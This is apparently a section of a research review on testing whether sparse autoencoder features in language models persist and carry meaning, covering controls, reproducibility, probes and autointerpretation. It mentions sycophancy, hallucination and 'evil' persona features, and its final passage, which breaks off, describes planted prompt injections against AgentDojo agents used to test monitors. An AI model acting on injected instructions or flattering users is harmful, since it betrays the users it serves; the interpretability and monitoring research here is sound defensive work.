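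The scores for all features average over the features active in each text, so they should lie closer to the score of whichever group has more active features. The rounded figures imply that high-level features made up roughly 50% to 75% of the active features in the original Pythia SAE, but only 15% to 45% in the retrained one. The two SAEs therefore seem to have used the high-level group quite differently. Accidentally swapped columns in the later paper would also fit these numbers, but wouldn't explain why Luo and colleagues found no clear difference in $R_j(\tau)$ between the two groups.

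The score can't yet show which group is smoother in Pythia. The agreement for Gemma is reassuring but comes from only two published training runs. Using the score requires training at least three SAEs with different seeds, excluding outlier tokens, and dividing each feature's activations by their maximum so that size doesn't affect the comparison. Even then, the score measures how abruptly a feature's activation changes, not how long the feature stays active.

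### Words that keep recurring

A feature that detects a single word can look persistent because documents repeat their vocabulary. Suppose a feature fires only on "enzyme", which makes up 1% of the tokens in biochemistry texts and appears nowhere else. If those texts are 1% of all documents, the feature's base rate is 0.01%. But 100 tokens after one "enzyme", the chance of finding another is about 1%, so the re-activation ratio is about 100.

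The shuffled control doesn't rule this out, because it removes the repeated words along with the subject. Comparing the re-activation ratio with $R_j$ is more helpful. If the hidden state contains no enzyme signal between mentions, $R_j(100)$ for this feature is about 0.01, since 99% of the later tokens contribute nothing. A high re-activation ratio with a very low $R_j$ therefore suggests a recurring word.

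The trigger can also be a common token. Luo and colleagues found that slower features fire on punctuation and conjunctions more often than the frequency of these tokens would predict, while faster features tend to fire on nouns. A feature that fires on commas in physics texts activates again in nearly every sentence. It may still carry information about physics, which one can check by comparing its activations on commas in physics texts and in other texts.

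*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* directly tests for trigger words with a method called token injection. It takes the 100 features in each dictionary that best separate reasoning text from ordinary web text, finds the tokens with the highest average activation for each feature, and inserts a few of them into web text. The simplest version adds three tokens at the start, spreads them through the text, or replaces random words with them. Other versions insert two- or three-token phrases, or tokens together with the words that usually precede them.

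The paper then compares the feature's highest activation with and without the insertion. It counts a difference of at least 0.8 standard deviations as a strong effect and one between 0.2 and 0.8 as a medium or weak effect. These are some of its results, as a percentage of the 100 features:

| Model and layer | Type of reasoning text | Strong effect | Medium or weak effect | No clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
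| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 23 | 22 | 55 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | General questions | 33 | 23 | 44 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 63 | 27 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22 | General questions | 47 | 31 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | Mathematics | 46 | 31 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | General questions | 25 | 34 | 41 |

In each of the 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of features responded. The paper classifies each feature by its strongest response to any type of insertion, which makes a positive result more likely. Still, strong effects in up to two-thirds of the features are hard to dismiss.

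This result means something different for a topic feature. Inserting "wait" into a news report doesn't turn it into reasoning, but inserting "chlorophyll" into a text on tax law does introduce some plant biology, so a genuine topic feature should respond at that word. To test persistence, one can insert the word once and follow the activation and the projection over the next 50 tokens. If both return to normal within a few tokens but stay high in real biology texts, recurring words or a continuing subject must be keeping the feature active in those texts.

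A quicker check is the token concentration ratio used in the same paper, which is the share of a feature's total activation that comes from its 30 most activating tokens. In Gemma-3-4B, this ratio was lower in the middle layers than in early or late ones, so word detectors are probably less of a concern in the middle layers. But the ratio is reliable only with plenty of text. In a sample of 64,000 tokens, a feature active on 0.1% of them fires only 64 times, so 30 different tokens could easily account for more than half of its activation, whatever it represents.

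### A paraphrase control

Rewording a passage separates its subject from its words more directly. The paper on reasoning features asked a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to produce two kinds of counterexample for each of 248 features that had not responded to token injection, in up to ten rounds per feature. The first was text without reasoning that raised the feature's activation above half of its maximum on reasoning text. The second was a paraphrase of the reasoning passages that had activated the feature most, with an activation below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature.

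This shows that counterexamples exist, but not that they are common. The language model could search until it found some, and it also made the final classification. Passages chosen for extremely high activation will also tend to activate the feature less after almost any change. Researchers studying persistence should therefore choose passages at random from texts on the subject and write the paraphrases before looking at any activations.

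For the plant-biology feature, one could prepare three versions of each passage. The original describes how leaves use chlorophyll to capture sunlight. The paraphrase describes the same process without any of the 30 tokens that most activate the feature. The third version keeps those tokens but changes the subject, for instance to a shop that sells a paint called "Chlorophyll" and table leaves that fade in sunlight.

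| What drives the feature | Original | Same subject, different words | Same words, different subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Active throughout | Active throughout | Mostly inactive |
| Particular words | Active at those words | Mostly inactive | Active at those words |
| Both together | Active throughout | Weaker | Weaker |

The comparison should cover the projection as well as the activation, because a weaker signal may fall below the encoder's threshold. It also helps to include paraphrases that keep the trigger words and reword everything else. If the feature weakens just as much in these paraphrases, their style may be the cause.

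### Luck in the sample and in training

With 16,384 features to choose from, some will look persistent by chance. The top 1% in a ranking based on a small set of texts will include some features whose activations happened to cluster in those texts. Selecting features on half of the documents and measuring their persistence on the other half removes this bias.

Testing whether a feature arose by chance in training requires training more SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the random initialisation. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with at most 64 active per token. They counted a feature as present in another run if that run had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10%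 reappeared in at most 5% of runs.

Most of the features that rarely reappeared detected surface details. Their automatic explanations contained the word "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for the reproducible features. Removing them also damaged the SAE's reconstruction less than removing reproducible features did, even when four times as many were removed to allow for how rarely they fire. The share of rarely reappearing features fell with more training but levelled off near 8% after 10 billion tokens.

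Reproducibility also depends on the sparsity budget. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M at each of three budgets. The share of features that appeared in all three runs was 64% with a budget of 64, 56% with 128 and 3.4% with 256. With a budget of 256, 69% of the features never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues found a smaller decline, from 62% with a budget of 32 to 50% with 80. These results are encouraging for the temporal dictionaries, which mostly use a budget of 20, but neither study tested them.

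Two features with similar decoder directions could respond to different inputs, so Lim and colleagues also compared their activations. The median correlation between matched features was 0.90 for budgets of 64 and 128, and at most 0.03 between a feature and its second-best match. But in both studies, every run processed the training data in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes the runs easier to match, so SAEs trained on reordered data may share fewer features.

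For people who can train only one SAE, Lim and colleagues also predicted reproducibility from six statistics of a single run, with an AUC of 0.87. The best single predictor was how closely a feature's decoder direction resembles those of its ten nearest neighbours. Contrary to their expectations, features in crowded regions were more reproducible than isolated ones. Such predictions are useful for screening features but can't replace a second training run for a feature that a study depends on.

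### How similar are unrelated dictionaries?

A threshold of 0.7 means something only if unrelated dictionaries rarely reach it. If $m$ directions are spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, the best match for a given direction has a cosine similarity of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{d}}.$$

For 16,384 features, this formula gives 0.16 in Pythia-160M and 0.09 in Gemma-2-2B, both slight overestimates. Real decoder directions are not spread evenly, so Lim and colleagues used a more realistic baseline. They randomly rotated one of two dictionaries, which preserves the angles between its features but removes any correspondence with the other dictionary. After the rotation, no feature had a match above 0.7.

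The random baseline is more important for averages over a whole dictionary, where moderate similarities can look impressive. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* used it to track SAEs during training on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the average best match between runs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and ended at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random level. Stopping training when the loss levelled off would have produced a dictionary that reconstructs well but is hardly reproducible.

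Liu also reports that resampling dead features, a common way to bring them back into use, raised the similarity to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it then fell below the level of SAEs trained without resampling. A single measurement early in training could therefore suggest excellent reproducibility where there is little.

### Does a feature keep its timescale?

These studies all test whether a feature reappears, but a persistence study also has to test whether it is slow again when it does. Luo and colleagues got similar distributions from different starting coefficients, but this doesn't show that the same features were slow each time, because the coefficients could have moved to different features. They also varied only the starting coefficients, which is a weaker test than changing the initialisation of the whole SAE.

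A better test would match the features of two fully independent runs by decoder direction and correlate the coefficients of the matched features. It should also count how many of the 164 slow features have a match, and how many of those matches are in the other run's slow group. If timescales were assigned at random, only about 1% of the matches would be in that group.

A slow feature without a match isn't necessarily an artefact. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that rarely reappear individually still occupy much the same subspace in each run. In a synthetic test, they placed 20 true features in a two-dimensional plane. Different SAEs learned different directions in this plane, and individual features reappeared only about 25% of the time.

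One can also compare the slow features as a group, by measuring how much of each slow direction's squared length lies in the space spanned by the other run's slow features. For random directions, this share would be 164/768, or 21%, in Pythia and 7% in Gemma. A much higher share would mean that the runs locate slow information in similar subspaces, even if they divide it into features differently.

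### Language models that have learned nothing

Another way to find artefacts is to apply the same method to a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. Its features can reflect only the text and the architecture. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, especially with larger models, automatic explanations of features from the randomised models scored about as well as those from the trained models.

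Features from random models usually fired on fewer distinct tokens than those from trained models. Unlike features from trained models, they also didn't become less tied to particular tokens in deeper layers. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of reproducible features fell sharply, although explanations could still score highly.

A model with random weights might well show some persistence. Its attention layers mix earlier tokens into each hidden state, and if they weight those tokens roughly equally, the mixture at token 200 is almost the same as at token 201. Documents that repeat their vocabulary would strengthen the effect. Measuring $R_j(\tau)$ on a copy of the model with random weights would show how much persistence arises this way. Only the persistence above that level in the trained model would be learned.

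### Dictionaries with random parts

One can also keep the language model and randomise the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the layer that Luo and colleagues and Bhalla and colleagues also studied. In one version, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder learns. In another, the encoder's weights stay random while the decoder and the activation thresholds learn. In a third, called "soft-frozen", the decoder directions can move but must each keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting direction.

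With about 160 active features per token, a normal SAE explained 85% of the variance, the soft-frozen version 79%, the random-encoder version 60% and the random-decoder version 58%. Yet in a test that used the single best feature to identify properties such as the topic of a news article, a random decoder matched a trained one in at least one setting, both with an accuracy of 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues explain that with tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by chance. A feature found by searching a large dictionary for one that follows a particular topic could therefore also be a chance match.

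The soft-frozen version came closest to the normal SAE on most measures, but it is the least random of the three. A cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point allows 36% of a direction's squared length to be new, and the encoder learns freely. The good results show that small adjustments to a random dictionary are enough for high scores. This is a weaker conclusion than saying random features do as well as learned ones.

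For persistence, random directions provide a baseline that requires no training. One picks a random direction in the hidden-state space and calls it "active" at the tokens where its projection is highest, as often as a typical feature. One then calculates $R_j(\tau)$ as usual. Hidden states at nearby tokens are similar overall, so even a random direction will show some persistence. (If its projections follow a joint normal distribution, $R_j(\tau)$ equals their autocorrelation, however rarely the direction is active.)

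The shuffled control doesn't establish that persistence is specific to learned features, because a random direction would probably also lose its signal faster in shuffled text, where the hidden states as a whole have less in common. If learned features have the same $R_j(\tau)$ as random directions, the persistence is a general property of the hidden states. It might still be interesting, but it would not show that the model maintains information about what the feature's label describes. A stricter control draws the random directions from the distribution of real hidden states, after removing outliers, so that they favour the same parts of the space as learned features.

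### Checklist

1. State whether each result refers to the activation, the persistent state or the projection. For a persistent state, repeat the measurement after shuffling the activations within each text.
2. Give an ordinary SAE the same running average, rank its features without using labels, and compare the two dictionaries with equal numbers of features.
3. If using the smoothness score, exclude outliers, rescale each feature by its maximum, and report at least three training runs.
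4. Calculate the share of activation that comes from the feature's 30 most activating tokens. Insert the main trigger words into unrelated text and follow the signal afterwards.
5. Test randomly chosen passages in three versions, with the original wording, the same subject in different words, and the same words on a different subject.
6. Select features on one set of documents and measure their persistence on another. Check them against positional features as well.
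7. Train at least one more SAE with a different seed and, if possible, a different data order. Report whether the feature reappears, whether it fires on the same tokens, and whether its timescale is similar.
8. Compare $R_j(\tau)$ with that of random directions that are active equally often, and with the same measurement in a randomly initialised version of the language model.

Items 1, 4 and 6, and the random directions in item 8, need only the existing SAE and more text, so it makes sense to do them before training anything new.

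## Testing whether persistent features carry meaning

A feature can pass all of these checks without having any useful meaning. It may persist because it tracks position, a page template or leftover context from an earlier passage. A feature with a good label may also fail to persist. For example, a sarcasm feature might reliably recognise sarcastic remarks but fire only at the first one, even though the sarcasm continues for the rest of a review. Most tests of meaning compare features with labels, such as the subject of a passage. These tests help identify persistent features that lack useful meaning, but checking whether a well-labelled feature persists requires measurements such as the re-activation ratio and $R_j(\tau)$.

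### Probing for subject, source and part of speech

Bhalla and colleagues compared the Temporal SAE with ordinary SAEs using the probes mentioned earlier, which predict a token's exam subject, source question and part of speech. They used the last 20 tokens of each MMLU question and gave each probe 1, 5, 10 or 20 features, or the whole dictionary. To choose features for a label, they compared each feature's average activation on training tokens with and without that label.

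The small probes are more informative because a probe with access to 16,000 features can combine many weak signals and may succeed even if no single feature tracks the subject.

The Temporal SAE identified the subject and the question much better than the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs did, with little or no drop in accuracy on part of speech. The same was true for both language models and for two other text collections, Wikipedia and FineFineWeb. In the Matryoshka SAE, the high-level group accounted for almost all of the accuracy on all three labels. In the Temporal SAE, the low-level group could identify parts of speech by itself, so the contrastive loss separates the two kinds of information better than nesting alone.

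Part of speech is also useful as a negative control. A feature that stays active for a whole passage cannot track a property that changes at almost every word, so a persistent topic feature should help predict a passage's topic but barely help predict part of speech. The Temporal SAE's high-level group as a whole does not fit this pattern, since it contains about as much grammatical information as the low-level group.

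Predicting the question label gives the weakest evidence that features carry meaning. A probe can only identify questions it was trained on, so its training and test tokens have to come from the same questions, at most 20 tokens apart. The test therefore mainly measures whether nearby tokens have similar features, which the contrastive loss rewards. This similarity can also raise a subject probe's accuracy unless the test set contains only new questions. Luo and colleagues avoid this problem in their subject test by holding out entire source documents.

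Held-out documents still differ in format by subject. European history questions in MMLU usually quote a long historical passage, while abstract algebra questions are short and full of symbols. When Luo and colleagues plotted the Temporal SAE's high-level features for Gemma on five subjects, European history separated from the other four, which remained mixed. A persistent feature for long quoted passages could produce that result. Training the same small probes to predict a token's position and the format of its text would show how much of the apparent subject information comes from these sources.

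### Spliced texts

A spliced sequence makes it possible to check whether features change when the subject does. Luo and colleagues gave their subject probe, described earlier, different shares of the dictionary. These are its AUC scores for Gemma on spliced exam questions:

| Share of features | Persistent SAE, slowest first | Persistent SAE, random order | BatchTopK, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
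| 0.5% | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 1% | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 5% | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The slowest 82 features provided nearly as much subject information as all 16,384. Starting with the fastest features often gave worse results than randomly selecting features from an ordinary SAE, so subject information is concentrated in the slow features.

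Luo and colleagues also ranked the features with the help of the subject labels. For feature $j$ and subject $c$, they calculated

$$s_{j,c} = \mathbb{E}\big[h_j^{(t)} \mid \text{subject } c\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h_j^{(t)} \mid \text{other subjects}\big],$$

and took the best features for each subject in turn. Ranking by persistence coefficient was nearly as effective, although it uses no labels. This is impressive, but the labelled ranking is not an upper limit. It scores features one at a time, so it may choose several that duplicate one another. It also favours features with large states, because it doesn't divide the difference by how much each state varies.

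The probe probably makes more mistakes just after a boundary between subjects, because a slow feature's state takes several tokens to fade. An AUC averaged over all tokens would not show this. Plotting the AUC against the distance from the last boundary would show how many tokens it takes for the dictionary's features to reflect the new subject.

Luo and colleagues also included the Temporal SAE in their test with four joined sentences, described earlier. The gap is the average similarity within subjects minus the average similarity across subjects.

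| Features | Running average | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slow features, state | Yes | 0.57 |
| Temporal SAE, high-level activations | No | 0.14 |
| Slow features, activations | No | 0.03 |

Luo and colleagues compare the first two rows and conclude that slow features separate subjects about four times as well. But they apply a running average only to the slow features. Without it, the Temporal SAE has the larger gap. A fair comparison would apply the same average to both. All three figures also come from a single sequence, so they have no error bars and may not hold for other texts.

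The gap of 0.03 between the average similarity within subjects (0.17) and across them (0.14) may underestimate how much the activations reflect the subject. Only 164 features count as slow, so at some tokens none of them may fire. Any two such tokens have identical slow-feature activations, even after subtracting the mean, so their similarity is exactly 1 whatever their subjects. This could explain why both averages are positive. One could instead add up each slow feature's activations over a segment and compare whole segments.

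Luo and colleagues ran another test that does not depend on averaging. For each feature, they found eight "partners" that often activate within 16 tokens of it. Three example groups of such features were about sports, clinical studies and family. The researchers then followed a 256-token segment of MMLU questions with a new document, either on the same subject or on a different one. The partners were more active when the subject continued, and the difference lasted up to 256 tokens into the new document. The feature itself showed a smaller difference, and random features with similar frequencies and coefficients showed none.

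The document changes in both cases, so the wording of one particular document cannot explain the result. This is good evidence that the groups respond to subjects, but it isn't evidence of persistence, because the new document's own words could activate the same group without any information left over from the first segment. The result also suggests that researchers should track a topic with a group of related features, since a single feature may miss much of it.

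### Events in a story

A spliced sequence changes subject abruptly, whereas the events in a story share characters and vocabulary. Lubana and colleagues compared features within and across events in the 50 synthetic stories mentioned earlier. The predicted code from Temporal Feature Analysis was substantially more similar within events than across them. The novel code, like the features of ordinary SAEs, had low similarity in both cases.

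Distance could explain part of this result. Two tokens from the same event are usually closer together than two from different events, and the predicted code is an average of earlier tokens, so nearby tokens share much of it. A better test compares pairs of tokens at the same lag:

$$B(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[s(z_t, z_{t+\tau}) \mid \text{same event}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[s(z_t, z_{t+\tau}) \mid \text{a boundary between them}\big].$$

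Here $z_t$ is the code at token $t$ and $s$ is cosine similarity. If codes ten tokens apart have an average similarity of 0.6 within an event and 0.4 across a boundary, $B(10)$ is 0.2. Distance cannot explain this difference, because it is ten tokens in both cases. Calculating $B(\tau)$ for a plain running average of the hidden states would show how much the learned attention layer adds.

That comparison would also help interpret another result from Lubana and colleagues. When they added noise to the hidden states, the predicted code's similarity map merged into larger blocks, as if small events had combined into longer ones. Its reconstruction also deteriorated more slowly than the SAEs' did. They interpret the blocks as evidence that the code contains structure at several timescales. But averaging cancels much of the noise that is independent from token to token, so a running average might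 be similarly robust.

In another test, they gave Gemma a long sequence of everyday words, such as "apple" and "car", instead of a story. The words were chosen by a random walk on a small graph, and the model could learn which words were neighbours only from the sequence. A two-dimensional plot of the predicted code clearly reproduced the graph, while the other codes did so only partly. This shows that the predicted code contains context-specific structure. But neighbouring words in the graph also appear close together in the walk, so an average of recent words might reproduce much of the layout too.

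### Features that outlast their subject

Bhalla and colleagues ran the Temporal SAE on a text that joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, a Wikipedia article on *Animal Farm* and a question about abstract algebra. The eight most active features mostly switched on and off near the boundaries between sections, but some kept firing in later, unrelated sections. The researchers suggest that the language model may retain past context and that the features detect it.

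A feature that still fires may reflect the earlier text, since it must be responding to something in the current hidden state, but there are other possible explanations. The biology and algebra questions share a multiple-choice format, and Darwin's letter may well contain some biology. The feature's label may also be too narrow, or a change in position may have pushed its score above the threshold.

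To find out, one can keep the later text B fixed and change the text before it. Let A be a text on the feature's subject and C an equally long text on something unrelated. The leakage $n$ tokens into B is then

$$L_j(n) = \mathbb{E}\big[f_j^{(n)} \mid \text{B after A}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f_j^{(n)} \mid \text{B after C}\big].$$

The average should cover many versions of A and C, so that one unusual text does not determine the result.

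| Where the feature fires | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| In B after A, but not after C | The hidden state retains information from A |
| In B after A, after C and on its own | B itself activates the feature, so the label is too narrow |
| In B after A and after C, but not on its own | Position, or some general effect of earlier text |

Even the first result could be an encoder error, because a change in the hidden state unrelated to the subject of A could activate the feature. A probe trained directly on hidden states to recognise that subject can check this. If the probe also detects the subject in B after A, the model's memory of A is the better explanation.

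In a Persistent SAE, the state will leak information about A past the boundary even if the language model stops representing A immediately, because the running average carries that information forward. The test therefore has to use the activations. If they stop representing A at the boundary and only the state still does, the leak comes from the method.

Leakage also affects how to interpret the subject probes. A spliced test counts only the current subject as correct. If the language model keeps information about the previous subject, a dictionary whose features capture that information may score lower than one whose features omit it. A higher score therefore doesn't always mean that a dictionary describes the model more faithfully.

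### Why automatic explanations favour local features

Researchers usually label features with automatic interpretation, or autointerpretation. A language model writes a short explanation of a feature based on the passages where it activates most strongly. A judge model then uses the explanation to predict whether the feature's activation exceeds a threshold in other passages. The score measures how often these predictions are correct. Luo and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for both steps.

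| Features | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, all | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Temporal SAE, high-level | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Temporal SAE, low-level | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Persistent SAE, slow | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Persistent SAE, fast | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Slow features score lowest in both models. The individual examples that Luo and colleagues publish score 0.86, 0.93 or 1.00, which correspond to 12, 13 and 14 correct answers out of 14. If each feature's score is based on 14 answers, the difference between slow and fast features in Gemma is about one and a half answers. What a score means also depends on how many of the test passages contain the feature. If only four of 14 did, a judge that always answered "no" would score 0.71, so 0.79 would be a poor result.

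The test suits fast features better. A fast feature for the phrase "U.S. Pat. No." has an obvious explanation, and anyone can check whether a passage contains it. Slow features activate in less obvious places, such as the punctuation and conjunctions mentioned earlier. Luo and colleagues found this by dividing all features into five equal groups by coefficient and calculating, for each group $q$ and type of token $c$:

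$$U_{q,c} = \frac{P(\text{token of type } c \mid \text{a feature in group } q \text{ is active})}{P(\text{token of type } c)}.$$

A value above 1 means the group favours that type of token. The result for slow features covers the slowest fifth of the dictionary, so it may not hold for the slowest 1%.

The feature in the earlier example fires only on commas in physics texts. A judge given the label "commas" would wrongly predict that it fires on commas in other texts. If the label were "physics" and the judge predicted activation at every token of a 100-token physics passage with 5 commas, it would be wrong 95 times. Yet the feature's state could stay high throughout the passage, which is what makes it useful.

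Luo and colleagues scored the activations, not the states, so their test shows whether people can understand what the encoder detects at one token. In a better test for slow features, the judge would read two passages and pick the one with the higher average state. The passages should have the same format and similar punctuation, so that the judge has to rely on the subject matter.

Even a high score has limits. Luo and colleagues cite McCann's work showing that different features may receive similar descriptions, and work by Tian and colleagues showing that explanations may not generalise to related inputs. The second problem is about sensitivity, or how reliably a feature fires on the text its label describes. A feature labelled "cosmology" that fires in only half of all cosmology passages can still score well if most test passages are either its strongest examples or unrelated text. Someone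 using it to measure how long a text stays on cosmology would see gaps where the text was still on the topic.

In Der and colleagues' work, four of the ten single-token features most strongly associated with an "evil" persona have similar labels, all about jailbroken AI producing harmful or dangerous content. If one of these four replaced another halfway through a response, a plot of the labels would appear to show a single persistent feature, although neither lasted. Persistence measurements should therefore track each feature by its dictionary number and use its label only for interpretation.

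### Identifying a text or describing it

Der and colleagues show that the choice of test can strongly affect how dictionaries rank. They made lists of up to 128 feature descriptions for each of 2,000 assistant turns held out from training. For single-token and nested SAEs, they ranked features either by the sum of their activations over the turn or by their strongest activation.

The first test measures discrimination. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, received one list and ten texts and had to find the text that the list described. The other tests measure coverage. A language model first summarised each turn in 24 fields, covering content, form, voice, function and context. Sonnet then decided which of two lists described the summary more completely, and in a separate test ranked all five lists. The last measure converts the summary fields and feature descriptions into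 vectors and calculates how similar they are, without using a judge.

| Dictionary and ranking of features | Correct text out of ten | Pairwise wins for coverage | Average rank for coverage (1 is best) | Vector similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 2.03 | 0.663 |
| Single-token, by strongest activation | 95.0% | 67.0% | 2.47 | 0.617 |
| Single-token, by sum | 87.0% | 60.2% | 2.36 | 0.647 |
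| Nested, by sum | 70.6% | 31.5% | 3.36 | 0.658 |
| Nested, by strongest activation | 57.3% | 3.4% | 4.79 | 0.640 |

The single-token SAE does best on the first test because one rare word can be enough to identify a text. The nine wrong answers were random turns, so most were probably about other subjects. If all ten texts were on the same subject but differed in tone or purpose, the turn-averaged features might do better. In the coverage tests, the summaries contain no quotations or close paraphrases, so a rare word helps much less.

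Even the coverage tests rank the nested SAE differently. With summed activations, it comes fourth of five when a language model judges coverage, but a close second when coverage is measured by vector similarity. The judge's choices also depend on the prompt format. When Der and colleagues supplied the beginning of Sonnet's answer, a common way to control its format, Sonnet's preference for turn-averaged features fell from 83% to 49%, no better than chance. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, preferred turn-averaged features in both formats, choosing them 83% of the time with the supplied beginning and 63% without. The preference for turn-averaged features therefore has some support from a second judge, but its size is very uncertain.

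The labels may also favour the turn-averaged SAE. The labelling model described turn-averaged features from whole turns and the others from individual highlighted tokens, so the turn-averaged labels read more like summaries. Relabelling the single-token features from whole turns would show whether the features or their descriptions made the difference. Der and colleagues acknowledge that the two labelling procedures differ.

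Neither test is enough to show that a feature persists, because a feature that fires only once can still help identify or describe a turn. But the tests help in choosing a dictionary for a particular purpose. Finding the one transcript that mentions a certain chemical requires discrimination, while judging the general tone of a response requires coverage.

### A length bias in preference data

Bhalla and colleagues also applied the Temporal SAE to Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which contains pairs of chatbot responses with the human-preferred one labeled. For 1,000 pairs concerning harmlessness, they averaged each feature's activation over each response and looked for features that were more active in the rejected ones.

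As expected, features for crime, violence and social etiquette were near the top. Other results seemed irrelevant, such as "transition words and phrases", "legal and formal language" and "quotes and speech". Bhalla and colleagues read the examples and found many pairs in which people preferred a short reply that was unhelpful or made little sense over a long, harmful one. Rejected responses averaged 49.2 tokens and preferred ones 37.8, a difference far too large to be chance. The seemingly irrelevant features also correlated more strongly with the difference in length than the safety-related ones did.

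This discovery is useful because a model trained on these preferences could learn to favor short answers. Anyone could have found the bias by counting tokens, but the features gave the researchers a reason to look. The Matryoshka SAE's features, such as "specific bicycle components", did not suggest a length bias. However, the comparison is informal. Bhalla and colleagues decided themselves which features were relevant, and the Temporal SAE's top result, "varied text concepts", was uninformative.

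The length difference can also mislead. A feature that tracks position and becomes stronger later in a response would have a higher average in longer responses, regardless of their content, and so would a feature whose running average needs many tokens to build up. Comparing only the first 30 tokens of each response would remove most of this effect. If "legal and formal language" is still stronger in the rejected responses, the difference reflects how they are written, not just their length.

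### What subject labels leave out

Most of the evidence above concerns a text's subject, which is easy to label and often recognisable from vocabulary. Many properties that people want to monitor are harder to label or to recognise in this way. Two chemistry answers can share a subject and much of their wording even if one is meant to teach and the other to deceive. The 24 fields that Der and colleagues use include intent, persona and factuality, but Sonnet produced a single verdict on the whole summary, so their results do not show how well the features describe each of these.

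In a separate search for persona features, they used contrasting instructions to make Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct act out or avoid a trait, removed responses that did not follow the instructions, and ranked features by how much more active they were when the trait was present. For the "evil" persona, a turn-averaged feature for insulting speech was 326 times as active with the trait as without it, and one for role-playing evil characters was 269 times as active. For sycophancy, the top features were about friendly farewells, praise and encouragement. These capture the tone of flattery, but not the more serious problem of agreeing with a false statement.

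Hallucination, in which a model makes up facts, gave the least convincing results. The top turn-averaged feature was labeled "Assistant declining to make predictions about uncertain future events", which is almost the opposite of hallucination. The feature may respond to discussion of future events, whether the model declines to predict them or invents an answer. A more relevant feature, for confident errors in chemistry, ranked lower.

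An example that Der and colleagues selected by hand looks more promising. A model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The active turn-averaged features included one labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles", while the active features from the single-token SAE covered only digits and numerical reasoning. But the puzzle feature may simply recognise a type of puzzle that the model usually gets wrong. An easy test would be to replace 95 with the correct answer, 88. If the feature stays active, it is responding to the type of puzzle rather than to the error.

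Speaker identity can be just as hard to separate from a simpler explanation, in this case token position. Lubana and colleagues found that the predicted code clearly separated user and assistant tokens in 1,000 chatbot conversations, but it also changed smoothly from early to late positions. They used only the first 350 tokens of each conversation, and most of these excerpts contained a single exchange. The user therefore usually came first, so position may explain part of the separation. Conversations with several short turns would make it easier to distinguish the effects of speaker and position.

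Some persistent information is grammatical, and subject-matter labels miss that too. In "The old man the boat", "old" is a noun and "man" is a verb, but this becomes clear only at the end. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarities between the predicted codes for subject, verb and object were almost the same in both versions, while those for ordinary SAE features varied greatly. They take this as a sign that the predicted code preserves the correct structure. This evidence is weak, because the model computed the hidden state at "man" before processing "the boat", and a code that blurred neighbouring words together would also show little difference between the versions.

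A more direct test of any of these properties would change only that property halfway through a text and keep the subject fixed. For example, an assistant could explain photosynthesis accurately for 200 tokens and then continue with plausible errors for another 200. The activation of a truthfulness feature should change near the first error and stay changed, while that of a topic feature should continue as before. A second set of texts should put the errors first, to rule out features that only track position.

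## Testing persistent features on long transcripts and by intervention

Most of the evidence for persistent features comes from passages of a few hundred tokens. Luo and colleagues trained on sequences of 256 tokens, measured persistence at lags of up to 512 tokens, and followed the trace of a malicious instruction for 350 tokens. Der and colleagues used the longest texts in any of these SAE studies, documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, to try out their turn-averaged SAE. Language models accept far longer inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which studies the 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Flash, gives a limit of 1,040,000 tokens for Google's Gemini, about 2,000 times the longest lag Luo and colleagues measured.

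### Following a prompt injection for 350 tokens

Luo and colleagues tested whether slow features retain a trace of a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker plants in text an AI agent will read, such as an email or web page. They used transcripts from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use software tools to carry out a user's requests. The agent was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and its tasks involved banking, travel and office software. Each transcript contains the request, a stretch of untrusted text with or without an injection, and the agent's later tool calls.

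They kept only attacks that failed. If the agent had sent money to the attacker, a monitor could have flagged the payment without retaining anything about the email.

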